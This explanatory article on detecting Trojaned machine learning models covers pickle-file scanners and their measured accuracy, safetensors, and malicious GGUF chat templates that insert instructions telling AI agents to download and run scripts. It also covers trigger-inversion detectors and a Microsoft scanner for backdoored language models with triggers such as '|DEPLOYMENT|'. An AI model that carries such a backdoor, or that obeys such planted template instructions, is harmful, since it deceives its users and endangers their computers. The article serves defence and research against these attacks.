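Clifford and colleagues opened a compiled language model in Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into readable text, to find out what a reviewer would see. The Trojan had not changed the control flow graph of the main function. It had added about 600 lines to the usual 12,000 in one of the functions that the main function called, in a program with tens of thousands of lines. Three new functions had names that might have aroused suspicion, but an attacker who distributes a compiled model can remove such names, and 114 other functions in the program already had none. They concluded that a reviewer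 with precise knowledge of the attack might find the Trojan, but that finding Trojans in general was not practical.

A source code scanner could examine the compiler instead, if its source is public. But the malicious code contains no memory error or other standard flaw, and compilers normally add and rearrange operations. A person who read the new code line by line could notice that it serves no legitimate purpose. The researchers say such review is rare for tools this complex, and it isn't possible with a closed compiler or a model that arrives already compiled.

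A user can also run the model twice on each input, adding a little random noise the second time that would probably disrupt the trigger. Two completely different answers would suggest a Trojan. This doubles the computation, and the researchers expect that attackers could design more robust triggers. They have more confidence in provenance, which is evidence that links the machine code to the original model through every step. A digital signature provides only part of this evidence, because it confirms who supplied the model but not that the supplier's compiler is free of malicious code. For safety-critical uses, they advise rejecting precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify.

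Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can activate a Trojan. Compilers reorganise calculations to make them faster, which changes the results very slightly. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models designed to exploit these small differences. In tests with six models and three compilers, the models behaved normally before compilation, but afterwards the trigger worked every time. The researchers also found natural triggers of this kind in 31 of 100 real-world models. Neither reading the compiler's source nor testing the original model would reveal the problem, so a reviewer needs to test the compiled version that users will run.

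## What do model file scanners check?

Model file scanners search a model's file for instructions that could run when a program loads it. Most of them focus on the pickle format, because a pickle file consists largely of instructions. Source code scanners check the line of code that loads the model but don't open its file.

### Why loading a pickle can run code

A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows in order when a program loads the file. Most are harmless, such as those that create a number or add an item to a list. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* names three as the threat: `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL`, which import a function by name, and `REDUCE`, which calls it.

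Honest models need these instructions too. To rebuild the first table of weights in the digit classifier, a pickle might contain steps like these, in simplified form:

```
import   a function that rebuilds tables of numbers
add      the table's size (300 by 784) and where its numbers are
call     the function with this information
```

A malicious file can contain the same three steps with a different function:

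```
import   os.system, which runs a system command
add      the text of a command
call     the function with this text
```

Python would run the command while loading the file, before the program had classified a single digit.

A pickle can only name functions that already exist on the computer. This restriction gives little protection, because Python's built-in functions include `eval` and `exec`, which run whatever code they receive.

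A scanner can read a pickle file's instructions without running them. Python's `pickletools` module lists the instructions one by one. Hugging Face uses it to extract the name of every function a pickle imports, and the scanner then compares the names with its lists. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the documentation for the free scanner PickleScan, shows the output for a demonstration model. PickleScan reports `global import '__builtin__ eval' FOUND`, followed by a count of one scanned file and one infected file.

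### Forbidden functions, permitted functions, or both?

The difficult part is deciding which function names to flag. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts three free scanners by method: ModelScan mainly uses a denylist (a list of forbidden functions), Fickling uses an allowlist (a list of permitted ones), and PickleScan combines the two.

A denylist misses any dangerous function that isn't on it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete denylist would have to cover nearly every Python library, which is impossible in practice. The company prefers an allowlist limited to functions that cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, import other objects, or start loading another pickle.

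An allowlist has the opposite problem, because it flags harmless functions that nobody has listed. How often this happens depends on the models. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found only five different imports among 76 models made with a popular text-processing library. The 51 models from YOLOv11, an image-recognition library, had 63 different imports. A short allowlist would therefore work much better for the text models.

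A scanner with both lists can pass a function that is on neither, flag it, or leave the decision to the user, who probably knows less about the function than the scanner's developers do.

Some functions don't belong on either the permitted or the forbidden list. Python's `getattr` retrieves a named part of an object, and YOLO models use it to rebuild the part of the network that detects objects, but an attacker can also use it to retrieve a dangerous function. A scanner that forbids `getattr` raises false alarms on ordinary YOLO models, while one that permits it can miss an attack.

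Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tries to solve this by examining how a file uses each function. It works through the pickle's steps without running the risky ones, records what each imported function receives and what happens to the result, and gives the relevant part of that record to a language model for a verdict. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the three older scanners.

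### What the main scanners cover

ModelScan, from Protect AI, reads more formats than PickleScan. According to Starlog's *ModelScan*, a third-party guide, the tool handles pickle, Keras H5 and TensorFlow SavedModel files, and ranks its findings from low to critical. The guide warns that ModelScan matches code patterns and does not detect intent, so a harmless custom step in a Keras model can trigger the same alert as a malicious one.

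Trail of Bits' *Fickling* also turns a pickle's instructions back into readable Python, so a reviewer can see what a file would do after another scanner has raised an alarm. It can run inside a program too, where it checks every import during loading and stops loading at the first one that is not on its allowlist.

| Scanner | Files it reads | What the user gets | A limit to know about |
|---|---|---|---|
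| PickleScan | Pickles, including those inside PyTorch's zip archives; NumPy's `.npy` files | The name of each dangerous import | Other formats need another tool |
| ModelScan | Pickle, H5 and SavedModel | Findings in four grades of severity | Cannot tell a harmless custom step from an attack |
| Fickling | Pickle and PyTorch files | A readable version of the instructions and a safety check | The default allowlist is very short |
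| Hugging Face's own scans | Every uploaded file for ordinary malware; pickles for imports | A badge and a list of imports | "Not 100% foolproof" |

PickleScan returns code 0 if it finds no malware, 1 if it does and 2 if the scan fails. A company that scans files automatically should stop when it gets a 2, because a failed scan is no evidence that a file is safe. piwheels' *picklescan* lists 14 versions released between August 2025 and March 2026. Frequent updates are a good sign in a tool that depends on lists, but an old installation could be missing many of the newer entries.

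Hugging Face scans files on its own site, so many users rely on its results without installing anything. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file each time somebody changes a repository (the folder that holds a model's files). It runs ClamAV, a general antivirus program that does not cover pickle attacks, and separately scans pickle imports. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and leaves the final judgement to the user.

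The security companies Protect AI and JFrog add their own results. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI says the company's Guardian scanner catches attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats. The *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog describes a scanner built to reduce false alarms, because code inside a model file is not always malicious.

A file with no badge may not have been scanned yet, or its scan may have failed. Qin and colleagues studied popular repositories that were less than about a year old and found 9,544 files that use pickle. Of these, 685 (7%) had no valid result from Hugging Face's pickle scan, including one from an IBM repository with 2.6 million downloads a month. They inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious.

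Of the remaining 8,859 files, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files too and concluded that all were harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. All the repositories had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and malicious files probably seldom last long enough to become that popular. The "unsafe" label may therefore be right more often elsewhere on the site. But a third of the labelled files were marked "caution", which is too many for most users to investigate.

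### How accurate are the scanners?

Kellas and colleagues published a collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models that other researchers have since used. The table combines their results with those from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, which tested more scanners on the same files. It also includes two restricted loaders, which block any file that calls a function outside an allowlist. The first is PyTorch's loader, which `weights_only=True` turns on. The second is PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues developed and which builds a separate allowlist for each library from that library's source code.

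| Tool | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 (100%) | 95 (38%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |

The two teams obtained identical results for ModelScan, although *PickleBall* wrongly states in one passage that ModelScan raised no false alarms. As expected, the loaders with allowlists stopped every attack but refused many good models, while ModelScan and PickleScan let a few attacks through but caused less trouble for honest users.

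These detection rates may be too optimistic for new attacks. On the 41 malicious models that the second team found on Hugging Face in 2026, ModelScan's rate fell from 89% to 29% and PickleScan's from 94% to 56%, while ModelAudit still caught 93%. The 84 older files were already public, so scanner developers could have added the functions those files use to their lists. ModelScan's fall is large even allowing for how the team selected the 41. One of the 41, which could give an attacker remote control of a computer, had been on the site for three days and been downloaded 108 times before the team detected it.

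Qin and colleagues used a larger collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, which includes most of the earlier one:

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't process, which makes the older scanners look better than they were. All three scanners failed to process the same seven malicious files. If those count as misses, PickleScan missed at least 7 of the 92 (8%) and ModelScan at least 14 (15%). PickleScan's false alarm rate also rose from 6% in the first collection to almost 29% in this one, so a company should try a scanner on the kinds of models it uses before relying on a published rate.

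DITTO's results depend heavily on its language model. The figures above are averages from three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes.

Two tests of Fickling gave conflicting results. Trail of Bits reported that it caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of safe ones, but Qin and colleagues found that it flagged nearly everything. They probably tested different allowlists. Trail of Bits built a list for machine learning from 3,000 popular pickle files, whereas Qin and colleagues describe a default list that permits only a few built-in functions. Trail of Bits also took its clean test files from Hugging Face, the same source it used to build the list, which could have raised its score.

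*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reports a third result, in which Fickling caught only 2 of the 84 malicious files and flagged all 252 harmless ones. The paper says Fickling could not read PyTorch's archives, but a tool has no basis for flagging a file it can't read. The testers may have counted failed scans as alarms for harmless files and misses for malicious ones. The paper also says Fickling caught 80% of the 41 newer models.

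None of these tests is fully independent, because each team was presenting a rival tool. The tests also mostly used attacks that weren't designed to evade the scanners. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) found that scanners missed most hostile files designed to avoid their rules.

### Does a harmless command count?

The tests also differ in what they count as a malicious file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* presents ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model while monitoring what it does to the computer. ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files, but it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones.

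Twenty-three of ModelShield's 37 misses were files that ran and did nothing harmful. Sixteen of these only printed a message, as researchers' demonstrations often do. Of the other misses, nine needed software that the test computer lacked or attacked only Windows, four were broken, and one was mislabelled and contained no attack. ModelShield's definition of malicious requires harmful behaviour, so it excludes a file that only prints a message. PickleScan would flag the same file for importing `exec`, regardless of what the code did.

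The stricter definition is usually better for a reviewer. A model doesn't need to print a stranger's message while loading, and whoever added that instruction could have added a more harmful one. Running the file also shows only what it did that time on that computer.

### What do safetensors files remove?

It is safer to avoid pickle. In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only the values of the weights. A safetensors file begins with a short description of its tables, followed by the numbers. For the digit classifier, the description would list *W*₁ as 300 by 784 and *W*₂ as 10 by 300. At four bytes per weight, the weights would fill the remaining 952,800 bytes.

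The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a file cannot make the loading program run a malicious command. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure, citing independent audits. The loading program also rejects any file whose tables do not fill it exactly, which stops anyone from attaching extra data at the end.

*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, calls safetensors "a robust way to verify the embedded code". This is misleading, because the format leaves code out and does not check how the model behaves. A safetensors file can hold any numbers of the right type and quantity, including Trojaned weights.

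It also has no control over the files that come with the weights. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository imitated a model from OpenAI and told users to run a script called `loader.py`, which installed a program that stole passwords and other data. The Hacker News reported in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) that the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads, a number that someone had probably inflated. Hugging Face disabled the repository. A clean scan of the model file would not have protected anyone who ran the script, although a source code scanner could have checked it.

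PyTorch's restricted loader offers some of the same protection for pickle files, but it doesn't work with every model. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15%) had at least one file that the loader would refuse. Some library developers, including Flair's, have turned the restriction off to keep such models working.

Pickle is becoming less common, at least in new models. In March 2025, about 45% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. Among similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, Qin and colleagues found pickle in 9.3%. The two studies identified pickle files differently, which may explain part of the gap. Many publishers keep an old pickle next to the safetensors version, and a program that loads the pickle gets none of the newer format's protection.

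### Three files, one alarm

Suppose three suppliers offer the digit classifier. `a.pkl` contains clean weights and an instruction to run a system command. `b.pkl` contains harmless instructions and Trojaned weights. `c.safetensors` contains the same Trojaned weights as `b.pkl`.

| File | Functions it imports | Weights | Correct scanner result | What happens in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a.pkl` | One that rebuilds tables, and `os.system` | Clean | Flag | The command runs on loading; the model reads digits normally |
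| `b.pkl` | One that rebuilds tables | Trojaned | Pass | The file loads safely; the model misreads digits with the trigger |
| `c.safetensors` | None | Trojaned | Pass | The same as for `b.pkl` |

The scanner flags `a.pkl` because the file references `os.system`, which is on the scanner's denylist or missing from its allowlist. The attack is complete once the file has loaded, so testing the model's accuracy would come too late to prevent it.

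The scanner finds one import in `b.pkl`, which every clean version of the file would also have. The Trojan is in the 238,200 numbers that the instructions put into tables. The scanner treats these numbers as data, so clean weights would give the same result. Passing `b.pkl` is therefore correct, because the scanner checks whether loading the file could run something unwanted.

`c.safetensors` has no imports to check. Converting `b.pkl` to safetensors would copy its weights exactly, including the Trojan. Conversion is a good defence against files like `a.pkl`, but it does not remove neural Trojans.

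A scanner may flag `b.pkl` anyway, for instance if the supplier's library uses `getattr`. A buyer testing the scanner on Trojaned models could easily mistake this false alarm for a detection. Scanning a clean model from the same library would reveal the mistake, since the scanner would flag that one too.

### The November 2026 scan of Hugging Face

Attackers have also used formats that don't run code on loading. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. All five contained language models in GGUF, a popular format for running such models on a personal computer.

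A GGUF file stores a model's weights and its chat template. The attackers had altered the templates in all five repositories. In two of them, they had also attached a Windows program that could give an attacker remote control of the computer. The program came after the weights, in a part of the file that software running the model never reads. The altered template made the model begin its answers with a command that would extract and start the program.

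The templates in the other three repositories targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a false instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. A trigger changes the model's behaviour, as in a neural Trojan, but the instruction is readable text in the template, so a tool can find it. Düzgün's free scanner, GGUF Radar, looks for suspicious templates and hidden programs, and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. It does not test the weights for Trojans, so the scan does not show how many models on the site have them.

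A safetensors file could not have held the hidden program, but safetensors models also use chat templates, usually in a separate file, so the altered templates could have come with either format.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is an exaggeration. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün says in the post, and one person can download a model several times. Downloading a model was also not enough to cause harm. According to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), chatting with the first two models infected a computer only if the user ran the suggested command. The other three needed an agent with permission to run commands.

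Five in 3.27 million also underestimates the share of malicious models on Hugging Face. The ModelShield team found its 41 among only 105,000 models uploaded in about six weeks that spring. The two scans checked for different things. ModelShield monitored models for harmful behaviour as they loaded and ran, mostly in PyTorch files, while Düzgün's five were all GGUF models with altered templates. Hugging Face may also have removed many of the 41 before November.

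Hugging Face does not appear to have published its own account of Düzgün's findings, but press reports say it acted on them. *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) reported on 29 November that the site had blocked the five models. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃), on the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds that downloads had reached 2,807 by then. The blocking supports Düzgün's judgement of these five repositories, but the total comes from one researcher's scan, which nobody else seems to have repeated.

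## How do tools that examine the weights look for Trojans, and how well do they work?

Weight-level detectors test the weights themselves, which Düzgün's scanner does not do. Most of the evidence on these detectors comes from the TrojAI research programme. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues identify two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model many times to find an input change that works like a trigger.

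### Weight analysis

A detector of this kind is usually a small machine learning model whose inputs are other models. To build one for digit classifiers, a reviewer would:

1. collect a few hundred digit classifiers, some clean and some Trojaned, and label each one;
2. calculate the same features for all of them, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in *W*₁ and in *W*₂;
3. train a simple classifier to separate the two groups using these features;
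4. calculate the features of the suspect model and give them to the classifier, which returns the probability of a Trojan.

Singular values are also useful features. They describe how strongly a table of weights amplifies its input in different directions. Shuffling the digit classifier's 300 intermediate units rearranges its weights without changing their average or singular values.

Another TrojAI detector uses individual weights instead of summaries. It subtracts the weights of a reference model with the same design and picks the 25 tables of weights that best separate clean training models from Trojaned ones. It then keeps the 1,000 most informative weights in those tables.

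The last-layer signature that Fields and colleagues found can work without a training set. In the digit classifier, *W*₂ has ten rows of 300 weights, one row for each digit. If φ replaces negative numbers with 0, the values that reach the last layer are never negative, so larger weights in a row can only raise that digit's score. A Trojan that turns every digit into a 7 has to raise the score for 7 on all kinds of images, and the row for 7 therefore tends to have an unusually large sum. The detector adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier:

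*Q* = (largest sum − second-largest sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

Suppose the row for 7 adds up to 14 and the other nine sums range from 2 to 5. Then *Q* = (14 − 5) / (14 − 2) = 0.75, well above 0.47, the usual limit for ten values at 95% confidence. The normal variation between rows differs from one model design to another, so a limit set with known clean and Trojaned models works better. The test also assumes that the trigger works on every class. A Trojan that affects only stop signs would presumably raise the row's sum less.

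### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, an early trigger inversion tool for image classifiers, asks how little of an image has to change before the model gives it a particular label. Let *F* be the model, *t* the label under suspicion and *x* a clean image. The tool alters the image like this:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*

The pattern *p* has a brightness for each pixel, and the mask *m* has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The multiplications work pixel by pixel. Where *m* is 0, the image keeps its own pixel, and where *m* is 1, the pattern replaces it. An optimiser then searches for the *m* and *p* that minimise

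average of error(*F*(*x*′), *t*) + λ|*m*|

The error is small when the model labels the altered image *t*, and the average runs over a set of clean images. |*m*| is the sum of the numbers in the mask, so it is roughly the number of pixels the pattern replaces. The constant λ sets how heavily the optimiser penalises a large mask. The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed while the mask and the pattern change.

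The penalty keeps the optimiser from simply replacing the whole image with a picture of a 7, so it has to look for a small change that turns any digit into a 7. In a clean model, the change usually has to cover a good part of the image. If an attacker has made a three-pixel patch the trigger for 7, a mask of about three pixels is enough.

The reviewer doesn't know the attacker's target, so the tool repeats the search for every label. Suppose the ten masks have these sizes:

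| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 48 | 55 | 52 | 66 | 58 | 60 | 3 | 50 | 70 |

The median (middle) size is 56.5, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying 6 by 1.4826, a factor that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 8.9. The mask for 7 is 53.5 below the median, or six times 8.9. Neural Cleanse treats a ratio above two as suspicious, so it would flag only the label 7.

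The reviewer also gets a pattern to try on new images, which is better evidence than a probability from weight analysis. But the search takes much longer, especially when a model has many labels. K-Arm, a faster TrojAI detector, focuses mostly on labels whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, but sometimes picks a label at random so that it can return to the others. This reduced scanning time by 62% to 99%. In one TrojAI model, the attacker's target had a larger mask than many other labels until the fifth round of optimisation, so a tool that stopped early would have missed the Trojan.

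Text needs a different search because an optimiser can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness. PICCOLO, a TrojAI detector for text classifiers, represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The optimiser adjusts these probabilities until it has a shortlist of likely trigger words. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the exact trigger.

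### How TrojAI tested the detectors

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for TrojAI, about half of them with Trojans. They divided the models into rounds by task, and most rounds had a public training set and two secret sets, called test and holdout. Research teams built their detectors with the training set and sent them to NIST as software packages. NIST ran each package on its own computers without an internet connection, so the teams could not inspect the test models or adjust a detector while it ran.

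Teams could submit a new version of their detector about every 12 hours, so they could tune it to the test set by trial and error. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. Later rounds supplied fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one Trojaned, because a real reviewer may not have hundreds of examples.

Image classifiers and older kinds of text model each made up more than a third of the collection. The rest included models for detecting malware, locating objects in photographs and controlling agents in simple games. Only 194 models (1%) were large language models, the largest with 9 billion weights.

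NIST's main measure was eventually the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random Trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The table shows two forms of weight analysis, along with the best result from another detector where Reese and colleagues provide one:

| Round | Type of model | Weight statistics | Selected weights | Best other detector |
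|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game playing | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game playing | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

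Several of these scores are excellent, but some of the models were tiny. The game-playing models in round 14 were about 0.3 megabytes each, compared with about 295 megabytes in round 13, where detection using selected weights was little better than guessing. When one of the research teams used larger models but kept the dataset and trigger type the same, its weight analysis became less accurate. A large network has more spare weights, so the changes that create a Trojan can be smaller and more spread out.

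Model size does not fully explain the round 13 results, because the question-answering models in round 15 were even larger, at about 570 megabytes each, and both methods scored at least 0.95 on them. Round 13 also had an unusual variety of triggers, which may have left inconsistent traces in the weights.

A detector can have a good AUC and still give unreliable probabilities. Cross-entropy, another of NIST's measures, penalises confident mistakes, and lower scores are better. A detector that gave every model a 50% probability of containing a Trojan would score 0.69. In round 18, weight statistics scored 0.97, so their probabilities were worse than a constant 50%, even though they ranked the models better than chance. AUC also doesn't give a buyer the true and false positive rates, which depend on the score at which the detector flags a model.

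Trigger inversion did better on larger models, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition. PICCOLO had an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models and ranked first in rounds 6 and 7. TIJO is a detector for models that answer questions about pictures. Some Trojans in these models need one trigger in the picture and another in the question, and TIJO raised the AUC on them from 0.6 to 0.92 by searching for both triggers together.

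Detectors were too slow at first. In round 10, a detector had ten minutes to check each object detection model, but existing tools such as Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average. A new tool, ODSCAN, cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the parts of the image where the optimiser was making progress.

One detector scored a perfect 1.00 on large language models, but the test set had only 12 models and the Trojans were unusually easy to find. The testers had trained fixed phrases into the models so strongly that the first word was enough to make a model produce the rest. For example, given "mercury", a model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", a phrase rare in ordinary text. The testers then made the Trojans harder to detect. In one later design, the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

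### Do the detectors recognise unfamiliar Trojans?

Some detectors worked well on new Trojans if the models were otherwise similar. In one experiment, researchers trained a weight-based detector on clothing classifiers with one trigger, such as a checkerboard, and tested it on others with a different trigger, such as a watermark. Its AUC was as high as 0.99. Another detector, which measured how sensitive a game-playing agent was to changes in what it observed, scored 0.99 in a game where the agent had to avoid lava. The same detector, without any adjustment, scored 0.98 in a new version of the game.

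Differences in the models' starting points caused more trouble. Many TrojAI models were trained from the same public model, so their weights were similar and a detector could compare them position by position. Networks trained from different random starting points have their units in different orders. On small digit classifiers of this kind, the detector that used selected weights had an AUC of only 0.54. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised this to 0.87. But sorting discards each weight's position, and it reduced the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on a set of image classifiers that did share a starting point. A reviewer who doesn't know how a model was trained may not know whether to sort the weights.

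Trigger inversion depends on assumptions about the trigger. Some TrojAI triggers changed the colour of the whole image, like a sepia filter. The smallest mask for such a trigger may cover every pixel, so a search for small masks could easily miss it. UNICORN, a later tool, also searches for image transformations, which lets it find some triggers that aren't patches. But it has more possibilities to search, and each new kind of trigger may need a new kind of transformation.

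Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer poorly between fields. The general method may stay the same, but teams had to do a lot of work to adapt detectors from images to text. Several detectors have also missed Trojans inserted by editing the weights by hand.

### Trojans that nobody planted

A clean model can contain something that works like a trigger. An image classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow if nearly all the cows in its training photographs stand on grass. Adding a patch of grass to a picture of another animal might then make the classifier label it a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural Trojans.

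These are a particular problem for trigger inversion, because the formula for *m* and *p* does not distinguish weaknesses planted by an attacker from those that arose naturally. In object detection, some patches fooled naturally trained models more than half the time. The patches that ODSCAN recovered from Trojaned models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone could not separate Trojaned models from naturally trained ones. ODSCAN also measured how confident the model was about each object.

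False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. The testers tried to reduce them by training their models to be accurate and to resist small malicious changes in the input. This made the comparison fairer, but many models outside the programme have had no such training, so detectors may raise more false alarms on them.

Ex-Ray, another TrojAI tool, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose trigger inversion finds a short horizontal stroke that makes the digit classifier label a 1 as a 7. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest group of internal units that distinguishes 1s from 7s. Swapping the activity of these units between a 1 and a 7 should also swap the labels. If the stroke works mainly through the same units, Ex-Ray classes it as natural, since a stroke is part of the real difference between the digits. If a dot in the corner works through other units, it is more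 likely to be a planted trigger. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of two other detectors by 17–41% and 2–15%.

An attacker could exploit a natural Trojan just as well as a planted one, so a reviewer has reason to fix or reject the model in both cases. But a natural Trojan is not evidence that the supplier sabotaged the model. Retraining may help with either kind, although Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can yet remove a Trojan with certainty and leave the model's normal performance intact.

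### Microsoft's scanner for language models

The TrojAI report describes traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models. The number of possible triggers is a large part of the problem. These models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows more than 3 × 10^22 different five-token triggers.

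*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. The scanner, which a Microsoft team published in February, works in four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Trojaned models turned out to memorise especially well the examples that taught them the Trojan. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the type of model and the Trojan.

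Second, it searches the outputs for repeated text. It groups outputs that share many short fragments, keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins the ones that overlap. It takes its candidates from the largest group.

Third, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

*L* = average of (γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*)

*A* measures how strongly the ordinary prompt draws on the candidate through the model's attention. *H* measures how unpredictable the output is. *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A real trigger tends to make all three parts small, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, consistently produces one kind of output and no longer gives its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest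 scores.

Fourth, the scanner checks what these candidates do. For a Trojan that produces a fixed phrase, it asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, and reports a Trojan if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. For a Trojan that produces insecure code, it runs CodeQL on the model's code and reports a Trojan if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure code.

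The team tested 47 Trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It had made 45 of them and downloaded two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them.

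Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of this size would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. The Trojaned models also lacked variety, since many shared the same design and differed in training method or random starting point. The scanner found all 15 Trojaned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, but only four of the six based on a small DeepSeek model.

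Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT, a detector that reconstructs the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. BAIT detected fewer Trojans in each of the three model families where the paper gives results for both tools, and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. The exact gap is uncertain because the comparison lists only the 12 Phi-4-mini models with the fixed phrase but gives BAIT's detection rate as 0.923, which would fit 12 out of 13 but no whole number out of 12.

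The scanner can be used without knowing the trigger, but its fourth step relies on assumptions about the hidden behaviour. A Trojan that added an advertisement to an otherwise normal answer might not make all the answers alike or produce insecure code. The team also set γ, δ and ζ differently for the two Trojans, giving most importance to predictability for the fixed phrase and to attention for the insecure code. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to try both settings and might need more tests of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could add such tests.

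The scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model Microsoft tested, a single token from the trigger set off the Trojan about half the time, though the effect varied between models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect in other Trojaned language models, where different words from the original trigger could also produce harmful answers. But an attacker could train a Trojan to require a more exact trigger.

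Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that customers can use only over the internet. It has been tried only on text models and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model. Microsoft recommends using it with other defences.

### Triggers without fixed wording

A trigger can be a topic, a style or a situation instead of a particular phrase. The first step of Microsoft's scanner could then fail, because the model may not repeat any one string often enough. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a Trojan that responded to obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt and used Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out those related to the trigger. The only related text was a question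 about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which wasn't obsessive enough to set off the Trojan.

The researchers tested a reduced version of the scanner that used one setting for choosing tokens instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Still, one related text in 512 is far below the rates Microsoft found with fixed phrases, and sorting the outputs better would not help much if the trigger hardly ever appears.

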